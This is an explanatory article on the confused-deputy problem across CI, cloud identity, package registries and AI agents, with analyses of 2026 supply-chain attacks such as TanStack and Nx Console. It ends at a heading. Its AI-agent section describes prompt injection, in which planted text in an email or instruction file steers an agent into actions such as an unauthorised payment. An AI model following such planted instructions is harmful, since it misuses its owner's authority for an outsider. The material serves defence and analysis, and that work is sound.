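# The confused-deputy problem in developer toolchains: CI, cloud identity, package registries and AI agents

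## What a confused deputy is, and the parts of a developer toolchain

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, about a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. The same problem now occurs throughout the developer toolchain, the programs and services people use to write, test, publish and run code. Many of these programs hold keys and permissions and also process files, text and code from people who have neither.

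### Hardy's compiler

The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls his account "nearly true" and says he changed only inessential details.

Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. Customers did not have permission to write there, so the compiler needed its own. The operating system offered a "home files license", which let a program write to files in the directory where it was stored.

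SYSX also held the file with the billing information. One user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. Tymshare lost the billing information when the debugging output overwrote it.

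It is hard to say which piece of software was at fault. Hardy considers several ways to have the compiler check the file name, but the name does not show whether the person who typed it has the right to write to that file. Banning names in other directories would break a useful feature, since people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Banning SYSX would have required foresight, because the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It would also block anyone with legitimate access to SYSX who wanted output there. Banning only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and the compiler would need a new version whenever someone added another.

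Hardy points out that the output code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the licence. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

His diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". The customer who ran it lent it their own authority, and the licence supplied a second authority from Tymshare. The compiler was supposed to use the licence to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output. But a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use, so the operating system treated the compiler as one program with one pooled set of rights.

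Tymshare added a system call, "switch hats", that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before it opened a file. A request to open the billing file under the customer's authority would then fail. This fixed the compiler's problem but little else. Some applications needed more than two authorities, and nobody saw an obvious way to extend the hats to permissions that didn't involve files. The changes also spread through the system. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors". New permissions opened holes in programs that had been secure, while new restrictions broke working programs.

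### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's pooled rights are an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". This authority applies to everything a program does, without the program specifying which permission to use. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens whenever a worthy person walks up to it. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

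Miller and colleagues make the same point as Hardy with a simplified version of his story, in which the compiler itself maintains the billing file. The compiler was allowed to write to that file but used its permission for the wrong purpose. A program cannot keep track of what each permission is for if it cannot tell its permissions apart.

Hardy's preferred alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. His compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, and the compiler would never need to look at a file name. A Unix file descriptor, the handle a program uses to refer to an open file, is close to a capability. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*,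 show how a small launcher program could open the debugging file with its own limited rights and pass only the handle to the compiler. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capabilities stop many confused-deputy attacks but not all of them.

### Confused deputy, Trojan horse or stolen credential

People now apply Hardy's term to a good many security failures, some of which have little to do with his compiler. A precise definition helps, but it is easy to make one too wide. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets out four conditions. Write Priv(X) for everything X may do, as a set of pairs (o, r) of an object and a right. A user U and a deputy D are in a confused-deputy situation if, for some pair,

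1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U),
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D),
3. U sends D a request, and
4. D exercises the right r on the object o as a consequence.

The lost billing file meets all four conditions, but so does the compiler's ordinary work. The customer could not write to the statistics file, the compiler could, and it did so because the customer ran it. Under these conditions, any service that does for people what they cannot do themselves would count as confused.

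A definition also needs to account for who picked the target. Replying to Miller (2026) in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a thread on a mailing list for capability researchers, Alan Karp gave a definition that he finds most people understand: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This excludes the statistics file, whose name was built into the compiler, but includes the billing file. Karp also complained that many people assume the deputy must have a bug, although Hardy's account of the output code should have dispelled that assumption. In a toolchain, what an outsider designates is often a version of some code, a command, or an address to send data to.

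Two other kinds of attack often get the same label. To tell them apart, it is enough to ask who performed the harmful act.

If the deputy performed the act, running its own code with its own authority on something an outsider chose, the case is a confused deputy. If hostile code performed it inside a program that the victim started, using the victim's authority, the case is a Trojan horse. Hardy calls this the "companion problem" because it has the same root, which is that a program on a system like Tymshare's gets all the rights of whoever runs it. If the attacker performed the act directly with a copied password or key, the case is a stolen credential, and the victim's software plays no further part once the attacker has the copy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems in which several AI programs delegate work to one another, makes the same distinction between a deputy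 and a theft. It describes the deputy's case as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended", whereas a thief replays the credential from a different context.

The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief from using it, and deleting a hostile program removes the Trojan horse. Neither step fixes a confused deputy, which still has its authority and still takes requests from the same people. A single break-in can involve all three problems, so each act in it has to be classified separately.

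### One change, from laptop to cloud

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in an open-source JavaScript library that online shops use to format prices.

The work begins on the developer's own machine. Programs there run under the developer's account, so each of them can read the developer's files and use the logins stored in them. To test the fix, the developer installs the packages on which the library depends. A package is a bundle of reusable code, and a package registry is a service that stores and distributes packages. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, which is also the name of its package manager, the program that installs packages. A package can contain an install script, which is code that runs automatically when someone installs the package. Since version 12, in July 2026, npm runs the install scripts of dependencies only if the developer has explicitly allowed them, as GitHub's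 *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. When it installs packages, the package manager acts with the developer's authority on input from whoever published them, often people the developer has never heard of. A hostile install script is a Trojan horse, because the script does the harm and the package manager only starts it.

Next the developer sends the change to the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its history. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub. The developer's software usually identifies itself there with a token, a string that grants whoever holds it certain rights at a service. A token is more like a key than like one of Hardy's capabilities, because it allows every use its rights cover and doesn't show which use the holder intended. At this link, the hosting service acts on code from the token's holder with the token's authority.

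Strangers have no such token, but they can still propose changes to a public project. They copy the repository, change the copy and open a fork pull request, which asks the owners to adopt the change. A maintainer who accepts the request gives a stranger's code the project's authority, so the maintainer should ideally read the code first.

A continuous integration (CI) workflow is one or more automated jobs that build, test or release code when something happens in a repository, such as the arrival of a change. On GitHub, a file in the repository defines the workflow, and the machine that runs it is called a runner. GitHub creates a new token at the start of each job. The token is limited to that repository and expires when the job finishes, which on GitHub's own runners is after six hours at most. Owners can also add secrets, such as stored passwords for other services. The job therefore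 acts with the repository's authority, and its input can come from anyone able to trigger it.

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares two triggers for pull requests from forks. Under the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, the job follows the version of the workflow file in the stranger's pull request, so GitHub gives the job a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. Under `pull_request_target`, the job follows the owners' version of the file and gets the secrets and a token that can write. This is safe as long as only the owners' code runs, but not if the workflow fetches the stranger's code and executes it, for example to test it.

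All three stages of a break-in can then follow within minutes. First, the job acts as a confused deputy by using its privileged position to run code that an outsider designated. That code is then a Trojan horse, running inside the job with the job's rights. Finally, if the code copies a secret, the attacker can use this stolen credential from another machine.

When the maintainers are ready to release the price library, another workflow builds the package and sends it to the registry. The workflow can prove its right to publish with a long-lived token stored among the project's secrets. A newer method, trusted publishing, uses an identity token, which is a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow a CI job belongs to, in a standard format called OpenID Connect (OIDC). As npm's *Trusted publishers* describes it, the package's owner names a repository and a workflow file,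 and npm then accepts new versions from that workflow based on its identity token, so the project doesn't need to store a long-lived token. For public packages built from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab, npm also adds provenance, a signed record of which source and workflow produced the package.

At this link, the workflow uses the maintainers' right to publish while acting on the project's source code and everything the build pulls in. Much like Tymshare's operating system, the registry can verify that a request comes from the right workflow, but not whose input led to it. If an outsider has manipulated the workflow, the provenance record will be accurate even though the package is bad. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance does not guarantee the absence of malicious code.

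Finally, a company that runs an online shop uses the new version of the library in its own product, and the company's CI workflow installs that product on machines rented from a cloud provider. Here too an identity token can replace a stored password. The company writes a trust policy, the rule that determines which identity tokens a cloud account (or a registry) accepts. In the exchange that GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes, the job asks GitHub for an identity token, which lists facts such as the repository, the branch and the event that started the job. The job presents the token to the cloud provider, which compares those facts with the trust policy. If they match, the provider returns an access token that carries the rights of a particular role in the account and works only for the duration of the job.

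In GitHub's example, the identity token expires five minutes after it is issued. A short lifetime is a good defence against theft because a copied token soon stops working, but it doesn't stop a confused deputy, which can request a new token whenever it needs one. The job acts with the authority of the cloud role, and its input is everything passed down the chain, including the price library and its dependencies.

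The chain is also a loop, because other developers install the new version of the library on their laptops, where it becomes an input to the next change. At every link, software accepts what the previous link produced largely because of who delivered it. An intruder who misleads one deputy may therefore not need to mislead any others, since the next one will treat the result as coming from a trusted source.

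### AI agents as deputies

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call services over several steps. Developers run agents on their laptops with the rights of their own accounts, and project owners run them in CI workflows with the rights of the job. In either place, the agent may read source code, bug reports, web pages and the output of other programs. The model receives all of this as text, alongside the request from the person running it.

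This makes prompt injection possible, where an agent reads an outsider's text as data but follows it as an instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes a form of it called agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent is likely to read, causing the agent to do something harmful. Developers also want their agents to obey some of the text they find. An agent loads a project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as guidance from the project's owner. Anyone who can change that file can therefore give the agent instructions as if they were the owner.

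*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's idea of two masters to coding agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever remote document or tool description the agent retrieved last. The comparison is a little loose, because both of the compiler's masters gave it some authority, whereas a coding agent gets all of its authority from its owner and none from an outsider's web page. But the outsider does choose how the agent uses that authority, just as the user at Tymshare chose how the compiler used its authority.

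*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to three differences from 1977, however. An agent's decisions depend on its prompt and on chance, so the same trick may work one day and fail the next. The authority behind an action may be spread over several people, agents and services. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, not as an explicit call to a program. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the limit that the user had only allowed reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The final service can confirm who called it but cannot detect that the request came from an email.

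*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but that language models are "inherently confusable". It concludes that users can only reduce the risk and the damage, and should perhaps not use a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This may well be right about the models, but it does not settle how secure the systems around them can be, because Hardy's remedy did not require the compiler to recognize when a user was deceiving it. An agent that has no permission to publish a package, and no way to get that permission, cannot publish it, whatever instructions it reads.

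## The developer's workstation

Developers' machines hold many of the credentials for a toolchain, and the operating system does little to stop programs on those machines from accessing them.

### What a program on the machine can reach

On Windows, macOS and Linux, tests, package managers and editors run with the ambient authority of the developer's account. The strictest boundary on these systems separates ordinary users from the administrator, and it protects system settings much better than it protects the user's own files. Some apps run in a sandbox, which limits what they can access, but developer tools usually don't, because they need to read files and start other programs.

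A program running under the developer's account can reach the source code, the GitHub login, package registry tokens, saved cloud logins, and SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to remote machines. A password manager helps protect the secrets stored in it while it is locked. Once the developer opens a session for command-line use, other programs under the same account may be able to use it too.

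GitHub's command-line tool shows how hard it is to store a token safely on a workstation. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool puts the login token in the system's credential store, a protected area for passwords, and writes it to a plain text file only if the store is missing or fails. But GitHub's *GH-AUTH(1)* (2024), a manual page for the tool, also lists a command that prints the token. A hostile program that cannot open the store may still be able to get the token by running that command.

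Malware authors keep lists of these places. Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal developers' credentials and use them to infect more packages. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, analysed a variant that appeared on 4 August 2026 and found that it searched 469 locations for credentials. An earlier version, whose source code the criminal group TeamPCP released in May, searched 189. The number of locations on Linux rose from 89 to 290, on macOS from 88 to 129, and on Windows from 12 to 50.

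The figure circulated widely after The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reported it on 3 September. The total combines three operating systems, so no single machine has 469 such places, and it counts every place the worm looked, whether or not it found credentials there. The kinds of places the new variant added are more informative. They include the configuration files of AI agents such as Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, along with those of CI software, cloud tools and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux, the new variant also tries to search the files of every user on the machine, including administrators, whereas earlier ones searched only the current user's home directory.

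The Hacker News argues that such worms target "reusable authority". The worm can copy everything, so the attacker can work out later which credentials matter and what each one gives access to.

### Install scripts and self-updating extensions

Install scripts have long been an easy way for hostile code to get onto a developer's machine. npm was late to block them by default. pnpm, a rival JavaScript package manager, had done so in January 2025, eighteen months earlier, according to release dates Stéphane Robert looked up in the npm registry.

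Blocking explicit install scripts does not stop all code from running during installation. GitHub (2026) explained before the release of npm 12 that npm also automatically started a build for some packages that had no such script. A dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could also include a configuration file that replaced the Git program, allowing code to run even when the developer had disabled scripts. Version 12 blocks both unless the developer allows them.

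Even so, the August worm used an install script four weeks after npm 12 came out, and reportedly reached more than 800 packages, according to GitGuardian. The new default protects only people who have upgraded. Hostile code can also run after installation. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, reported that a poisoned version of its Python package ran malicious code when a program imported it, which is the first thing most developers do with a newly installed package.

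Attackers can also get in through the editor. Many developers use Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) or an editor derived from it, and add features by installing extensions from an online marketplace. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* states that extensions run with the same permissions as VS Code itself. Even an extension meant only to change text colours can therefore read files, start programs and open network connections. Vivian Voss describes this as ambient authority and contrasts it with Capsicum, a capability system in the FreeBSD operating system. Under Capsicum, an editor could limit an extension to one project folder, but Voss notes that no editor does this on any platform.

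Microsoft relies on checks before installation instead. Its marketplace scans each new version for malware, runs it on an isolated machine and signs it. VS Code also asks users whether they trust a publisher when they first install one of its extensions. These checks help against crude malware from a stranger, but they are much weaker against someone who has taken over a trusted publisher's account. The user has already chosen to trust that publisher, and the signature shows only that the package came through the marketplace.

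Automatic updates make such an account valuable. The security company Aikido points out that a bad release of a popular extension reaches people who already have it, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to install it. Since June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing a new version (GitHub, 2026). InfoQ (2026) criticised an exemption for large publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. The delay came a month after an attack that used both ways in, one after the other.

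### Nx Console, 11 to 18 May 2026

Nx is a build tool for large software projects, and Nx Console is its extension for VS Code. StepSecurity (2026), a security company, reported that the extension had over 2.2 million installations. On 18 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the extension. Jack Hsu's *Postmortem* (2026), published three days later, explains how this happened and gives times in UTC.

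At 20:43 on 11 May, an Nx contributor installed the dependencies of a project that did not belong to Nx. One of them came from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. Earlier that evening, attackers had misused TanStack's release workflow to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The contributor installed one of these versions 77 minutes after it was published.

To prevent this, the project had configured pnpm to refuse any package version less than seven days old. But it had also pinned pnpm to version 10.14, and pnpm supports the rule only from 10.16. The older version ignored the setting without a warning, so anyone who read the configuration would have thought the protection was on. npm has since made unknown settings cause an error, a change its changelog lists alongside the block on install scripts.

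A script in the package then downloaded and ran a program that collected credentials. Hsu does not explain why the script ran even though pnpm 10 blocks dependencies' scripts by default. The package may have pulled in another dependency directly from a Git repository. Mistral, which was hit in the same wave, lists a file from a Git commit among the signs of infection, and npm's developers treated the scripts of Git dependencies separately.

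Fifty seconds after the install began, the attacker used the contributor's GitHub token to push a commit that added a CI workflow designed to send out the organisation's secrets. A forged author address made the commit look like the work of a trusted bot. (Hsu elsewhere gives 74 seconds for the first use of the token, which matches the time of the attacker's next action.) The attacker then deleted the records of workflow runs in several repositories. The runs were named after a common security scan, probably to disguise them.

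TanStack's compromise became public shortly after midnight on 12 May. Nx's internal repositories were clear, and nobody there yet realised that a contributor had run the package elsewhere. Late on 15 May, someone used the same token again with different software. Hsu suggests that the first attacker had sold the token, changed tools or had a partner. The last use recorded in Nx's logs was at 00:04 on 16 May.

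At 12:30 on 18 May, Microsoft's marketplace registered version 18.95.0 of Nx Console from the contributor's account. The upload passed the automatic checks. Open VSX, a separate marketplace that serves other editors, made the same version available at 12:33. According to Aikido, the attacker had added only 2,777 bytes to a file of compressed code, and the added code fetched a much larger program from Nx's official repository.

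Microsoft's marketplace emails publishers about every upload. At 12:36, a maintainer who wasn't expecting a release read one of these emails, which exposed the attack. The maintainer withdrew the version from there at 12:47 and only then thought of Open VSX, which doesn't send such emails. The version stayed on Open VSX until 13:09. Nx revoked the contributor's access around 13:58.

Several durations in the postmortem do not match its timeline. Hsu writes that the attacker had the token for about five days and four hours, but the first and last recorded uses are four days and a little over three hours apart. The summary says the bad version was live on Microsoft's marketplace for about 11 minutes, but that is the time from the email to the withdrawal. The withdrawal came 17 minutes after the upload.

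The number of victims is much less certain. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's telemetry recorded about 6,000 activations, meaning times an editor loaded the extension. One installed copy can be activated more than once, so the last number should be larger, but 6,000 activations from 69 installs and downloads would mean almost 90 for each. It seems more likely that Microsoft's count leaves out automatic updates, a possibility that Hsu also raises. If so, it misses the route that makes a poisoned extension dangerous. Nx advised everyone who had automatic updates on during those 39 minutes to treat their machine as compromised.

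The malicious code searched for SSH keys, for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials, and for the contents of any open session of the password manager 1Password. It also installed a back door that would survive a restart.

### Four causes and an open question

Hsu names four causes and holds that removing any one of them would have broken the chain:

1. The attackers compromised TanStack's packages.
2. The older pnpm silently ignored the seven-day rule.
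3. Any program on the contributor's machine could obtain the GitHub token.
4. A single contributor could publish Nx Console without a second person's approval.

The case for the second is strong, because any waiting period longer than 77 minutes would have stopped that install before the script touched any credentials.

The third is more doubtful. Nx recommended that its people run GitHub's tool through 1Password, which supplies the token only when the tool needs it, but Nx could not check who did, and this contributor did not. Using 1Password would have removed the easiest target, but Hsu lists open 1Password sessions among the things the poisoned extension searched for, so a similar program that arrived while the vault was unlocked might have got the token anyway. Hsu also says GitHub's tool writes the token to a file, whereas GitHub's documentation says it does this only as a fallback.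 Nx could not establish whether the malware read a file, requested the token from the tool or copied it from memory.

Whether the fourth would have broken the chain depends on which credential the attacker used to publish on 18 May, which the postmortem also leaves open. The logs show no use of the GitHub token after 16 May, yet the marketplace accepted the upload as the contributor's. The attacker may have taken a separate marketplace credential from the contributor's machine, or extracted one through the workflow planted on 11 May. Nx now requires a second person to approve the release workflow on GitHub, which would stop an attacker who had to go through that workflow. An attacker who already had a credential that the marketplace accepted directly could still publish, unless Nx also cancelled every such credential.

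### GitHub's internal repositories

One of the machines that a poisoned extension reached belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) includes a statement of 20 May saying that the company had detected the compromise on 18 May and that it involved "a poisoned VS Code extension published by a third party". The attacker had copied internal repositories and claimed to have about 3,800 of them, a number GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its investigation so far.

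That is weaker than a count from GitHub itself, but The Next Web's *GitHub confirms hackers stole thousands of internal code repositories* presented it as confirmation and attributed the theft to TeamPCP. The security company Sophos wrote that the thieves had reportedly offered the data for sale for more than $50,000.

The extension was very probably Nx Console, although GitHub did not name it. The date matches, and StepSecurity reported that Nx's chief executive, Jeff Cross, had confirmed that Nx was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of version 18.95.0.

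GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' own repositories. Some of GitHub's internal repositories did contain information from customers, such as excerpts from support conversations. The company began replacing its most important secrets the same day. By 26 May it was also replacing the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that customers run on their own machines. Those customers had to install the new public key before they could accept further updates. GitHub described this as a precaution and promised a fuller report at the end of its investigation. In its statement, GitHub did not explain how the attacker got from one employee's device to thousands of repositories.

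### Other companies in the same wave

The TanStack packages also reached OpenAI directly. The company reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had affected two employees' devices and taken "limited credential material" from some of the repositories they could open. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the credentials. The repositories also held OpenAI's app-signing certificates, so the company replaced them, and users of its Mac apps had to update by 12 June.

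After an earlier attack on another package, OpenAI had begun to set its package managers to refuse very new versions, but the two devices did not have the setting yet. Something similar happened at Nx, where developers also nominally had the right defence but it was not active on the affected machines.

Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device. Poisoned versions of its packages were available for a few hours on npm and on PyPI, the main Python registry. The npm versions did nothing because they referred to a missing file. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May and reported no effect on its infrastructure. But TeamPCP offered to sell what it said were Mistral's repositories for $25,000. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* called the claim unverified.

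Another victim, the security company CrowdSec, came to light only months later. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026), someone used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from a former employee's account, which evidently still had access after the employee left.

### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

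On 29 October 2026 a poisoned extension appeared in a third marketplace, that of Cursor, an AI code editor derived from VS Code. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that the marketplace offered a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Anthropic had not made this version.

The extension sent the attacker the computer's name, the user's name, the email address in the Git settings, and the names but not the values of environment variables, which often contain secrets. It then added the attacker's SSH key to the keys the machine accepts, and tried to switch on remote login and open a tunnel to the attacker's server.

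The remote login failed on most machines because enabling it requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked, and because the malicious code contained errors. Everything that needed only the user's rights still went ahead. The attacker's key and some background scripts stayed on the machine even after the user removed the extension, so Cursor published separate clean-up programs and advised affected users to replace their credentials. It also had the attacker's server taken offline.

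Cursor first said that at most 5,000 users were affected. The Japanese edition of its notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, as updated on 30 October, lists two bad versions instead of one and gives no number of users. It is unclear whether the 5,000 figure covered both versions.

Neither edition explains how the extension got into Cursor's marketplace. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), anoni.net's comparison of the press reports, cites a security executive who found that the upload came from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace. An Anthropic employee replied that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems or its staff's laptops, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which is consistent with the employee's explanation but doesn't prove it. As of 2 November, neither company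 had disclosed the details.

According to the same report, Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting. After VS Code introduced its update delay in June, a user had asked Cursor to copy it, in a forum post titled *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*. A two-hour delay would have covered the whole Nx Console attack but only a small part of this one, which lasted about 11 hours.

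### Which steps were confused deputies

The malicious TanStack script was a Trojan horse, because it did the harm itself with the authority of the contributor who had started the install. The role of pnpm is harder to classify, because the contributor's project required the package but the attacker supplied the new version that pnpm selected. By Karp's test of who designated the resource, pnpm was a confused deputy.

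An automatic update is a clearer example of a confused deputy, because the user does not ask for anything. The editor uses the user's authority to install and run whatever the holder of a publishing account releases, and it cannot distinguish the real publisher from an intruder. If an intruder releases a malicious update, the installed extension is another Trojan horse.

Whether the capture of the GitHub token was a confused-deputy attack depends on the detail that Nx could not establish. If the malware read the token from a file that any program on the account could open, GitHub's tool played no part. If the token was in a store that only GitHub's tool could open, and the malware had the tool print it, the tool was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its own access to the store for a program that had none.

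From then on the attacker mostly used stolen credentials directly rather than through a deputy. The commit, the deletion of records and the return on 15 May all relied on a stolen credential, and the upload on 18 May very likely did too. The planted workflow was an exception because GitHub gives stored secrets to CI jobs but does not show them to people with write access. The attacker therefore needed a job to fetch the secrets, and that job would have been a deputy. It is unclear from the public record whether the extension copied GitHub's own repositories from the employee's device or the attacker copied them from elsewhere with stolen tokens.

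## CI workflows that run for outsiders

The malicious package on the Nx contributor's machine came from TanStack's own release workflow. The attacker reached that workflow through a fork pull request, which anyone with a GitHub account can open, and had no maintainer's password or npm token. No maintainer approved or merged the pull request.

### Where a CI job gets its authority

A push, a comment, a timer or a new pull request can start a GitHub workflow, and what a job can do depends first on which event started the workflow. The event determines which version of the workflow file GitHub follows, whether the job gets the repository's secrets, and whether its token can write.

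The owners can narrow the token's permissions further. According to GitHub's guidance on securing workflows, an organisation or repository sets the default permissions to permissive or restricted. A workflow file can then set them for all its jobs or for a single one. Running tests usually requires only permission to read the code. Publishing with an identity token requires a separate permission to request one. That permission covers the whole job, so it is ambient authority that any program running there can use, including a test or a dependency.

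Jobs in the same repository can also share a cache, a store of files that one run saves and later runs restore. Most projects use it to avoid downloading their dependencies on every run. A job saves the files under a key, often computed from the list of dependencies, and a later job that computes the same key gets the same files. One job can therefore affect what another one runs.

### Why maintainers use the privileged trigger

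The ordinary `pull_request` trigger is too restrictive for some legitimate work, since a job with a read-only token cannot label the pull request. Maintainers who need more access use `pull_request_target`, which runs the job with the privileges of the base repository, the one that would receive the change.

People disagree about what the second trigger is for. *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) says GitHub built it for chores such as labelling, in which the workflow never touches the contributor's code. But GitHub (2026) wrote in June that the trigger exists because some workflows need to fetch a fork's code with elevated trust. Its examples are test-coverage reports that depend on a private package registry and checks that must log in to another service. It is not surprising that many maintainers adopted this risky use if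 GitHub itself describes it as the original purpose.

An attack on a privileged workflow that runs a fork's code is called a "pwn request". *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) quotes a 2021 warning from GitHub's security researchers that such a workflow is vulnerable even if it refers to no secrets. The job still has the repository token and can still reach the cache.

Other events carry similar risks. The table combines a comparison from the Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* with what Fiedler and Larson report about comments.

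| Event | Who can cause it | Secrets | Repository token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | People with write access | Yes | Usually write |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | No | Read-only |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone | Yes | Usually write |
| `issue_comment` | Anyone who can comment | Yes | Can be write |
| `workflow_run` (starts after another workflow) | Indirectly, anyone who can start the first workflow | Yes | Usually write |

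The last of these makes a safer design possible. GitHub Security Lab describes splitting the work in two, so that an unprivileged workflow handles the stranger's code and a privileged one then posts the result. It warns that everything the first workflow passes to the second remains untrusted. A number to print in a comment is fairly harmless, but if the second workflow executes a file it received from the first, the stranger can still run code with the second workflow's privileges.

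An attacker can exploit a workflow through a comment even if the workflow doesn't fetch any code. In April 2026, an attacker commented on a pull request to elementary-data, a Python package. The project's workflow inserted the text of comments into a shell script, so part of the comment ran as a command with access to a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and a release tag, and the project's normal release pipeline then published the malicious version to PyPI.

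### Precedents, including tj-actions

The best-known earlier attack on GitHub's CI system began with a different weakness. Workflows often use actions, reusable steps fetched from other repositories. A workflow usually names an action by a version tag, and whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code.

In March 2025, attackers stole a token through one action, reviewdog/action-setup, and used it to tamper with another, tj-actions/changed-files. They pointed all its version tags to malicious code that wrote workflows' secrets into the workflow logs. The *Complete Guide to GitHub Actions 2026 Security Roadmap* reports over 23,000 compromised repositories, but that is the number that used the action, and not all of them ran it during the attack or had secrets to expose. The workflows were confused deputies because they ran the attackers' code while still requesting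 the version their owners had chosen.

The same thing happened a year later with Trivy, a security scanner. The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* reports that on 19 March 2026 an attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main action and all seven tags of a related one. The malicious code ran before the real scan and then let it continue, so the affected workflows looked normal. StepSecurity traced the break-in to a `pull_request_target` workflow that someone had exploited three weeks earlier. The attack then spread to LiteLLM, a Python package whose maintainers used Trivy.

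The December 2024 attack on the Python package Ultralytics was closer to the later attack on TanStack. Both began with a `pull_request_target` workflow, went through a poisoned cache and ended with malicious releases on a public registry. An attack on Nx before May 2026, which Datadog Security Labs' *Case for GitHub Actions security* (2026) calls s1ngularity, also used a pwn request.

Astral, a company that makes Python tools, blames GitHub's "poor security defaults" and forbids the most dangerous triggers in its own projects. Fiedler and Larson also defend the maintainers, pointing out that the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by one line.

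### TanStack, 10 and 11 May 2026

Tanner Linsley wrote TanStack's postmortem on the day of the attack, with a timeline in UTC. TanStack's Router project had a workflow that ran under `pull_request_target` and built each pull request's code to measure how much it would change the size of the finished library.

The workflow's author had recognized the danger and noted in the file that the job handling the outsider's code was meant to stay untrusted. That job built and measured the code with read-only permissions, and a second job posted a comment.

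The attacker copied the repository on 10 May and gave the copy an unrelated name, which kept it out of searches for forks. They opened the pull request at about 10:49 the next morning. GitHub held back the project's ordinary test workflow, which had no privileges, because a maintainer had to approve it for a first-time contributor. The privileged size measurement ran on `pull_request_target`, which is exempt from that rule, so it started immediately.

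At 11:11, the attacker added malicious code to the pull request, and the workflow built it. At 11:29, the job saved 1.1 GB of files to the repository's cache under the key that the release workflow would later look up. Two minutes later, the attacker made the pull request identical to the main branch, so it showed no changed files. The attacker then closed it and deleted its branch, but the cache entry remained.

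Almost eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged a harmless fix from another contributor, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, and programs the attacker had placed in it ran during the job. They obtained an identity token and sent packages directly to npm, which received the first malicious versions at 19:20:39.

The malicious code had broken the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and GitHub recorded the run as a failure. Meanwhile a second merge had started another run with the same poisoned cache, and a second set of versions reached npm at 19:26:14. In total, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

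npm accepted them because TanStack had named this workflow, running on the main branch, as a trusted publisher. The identity token was genuine, and what it stated about the job was true. It did not show which program in the job had sent the packages.

### The three boundaries

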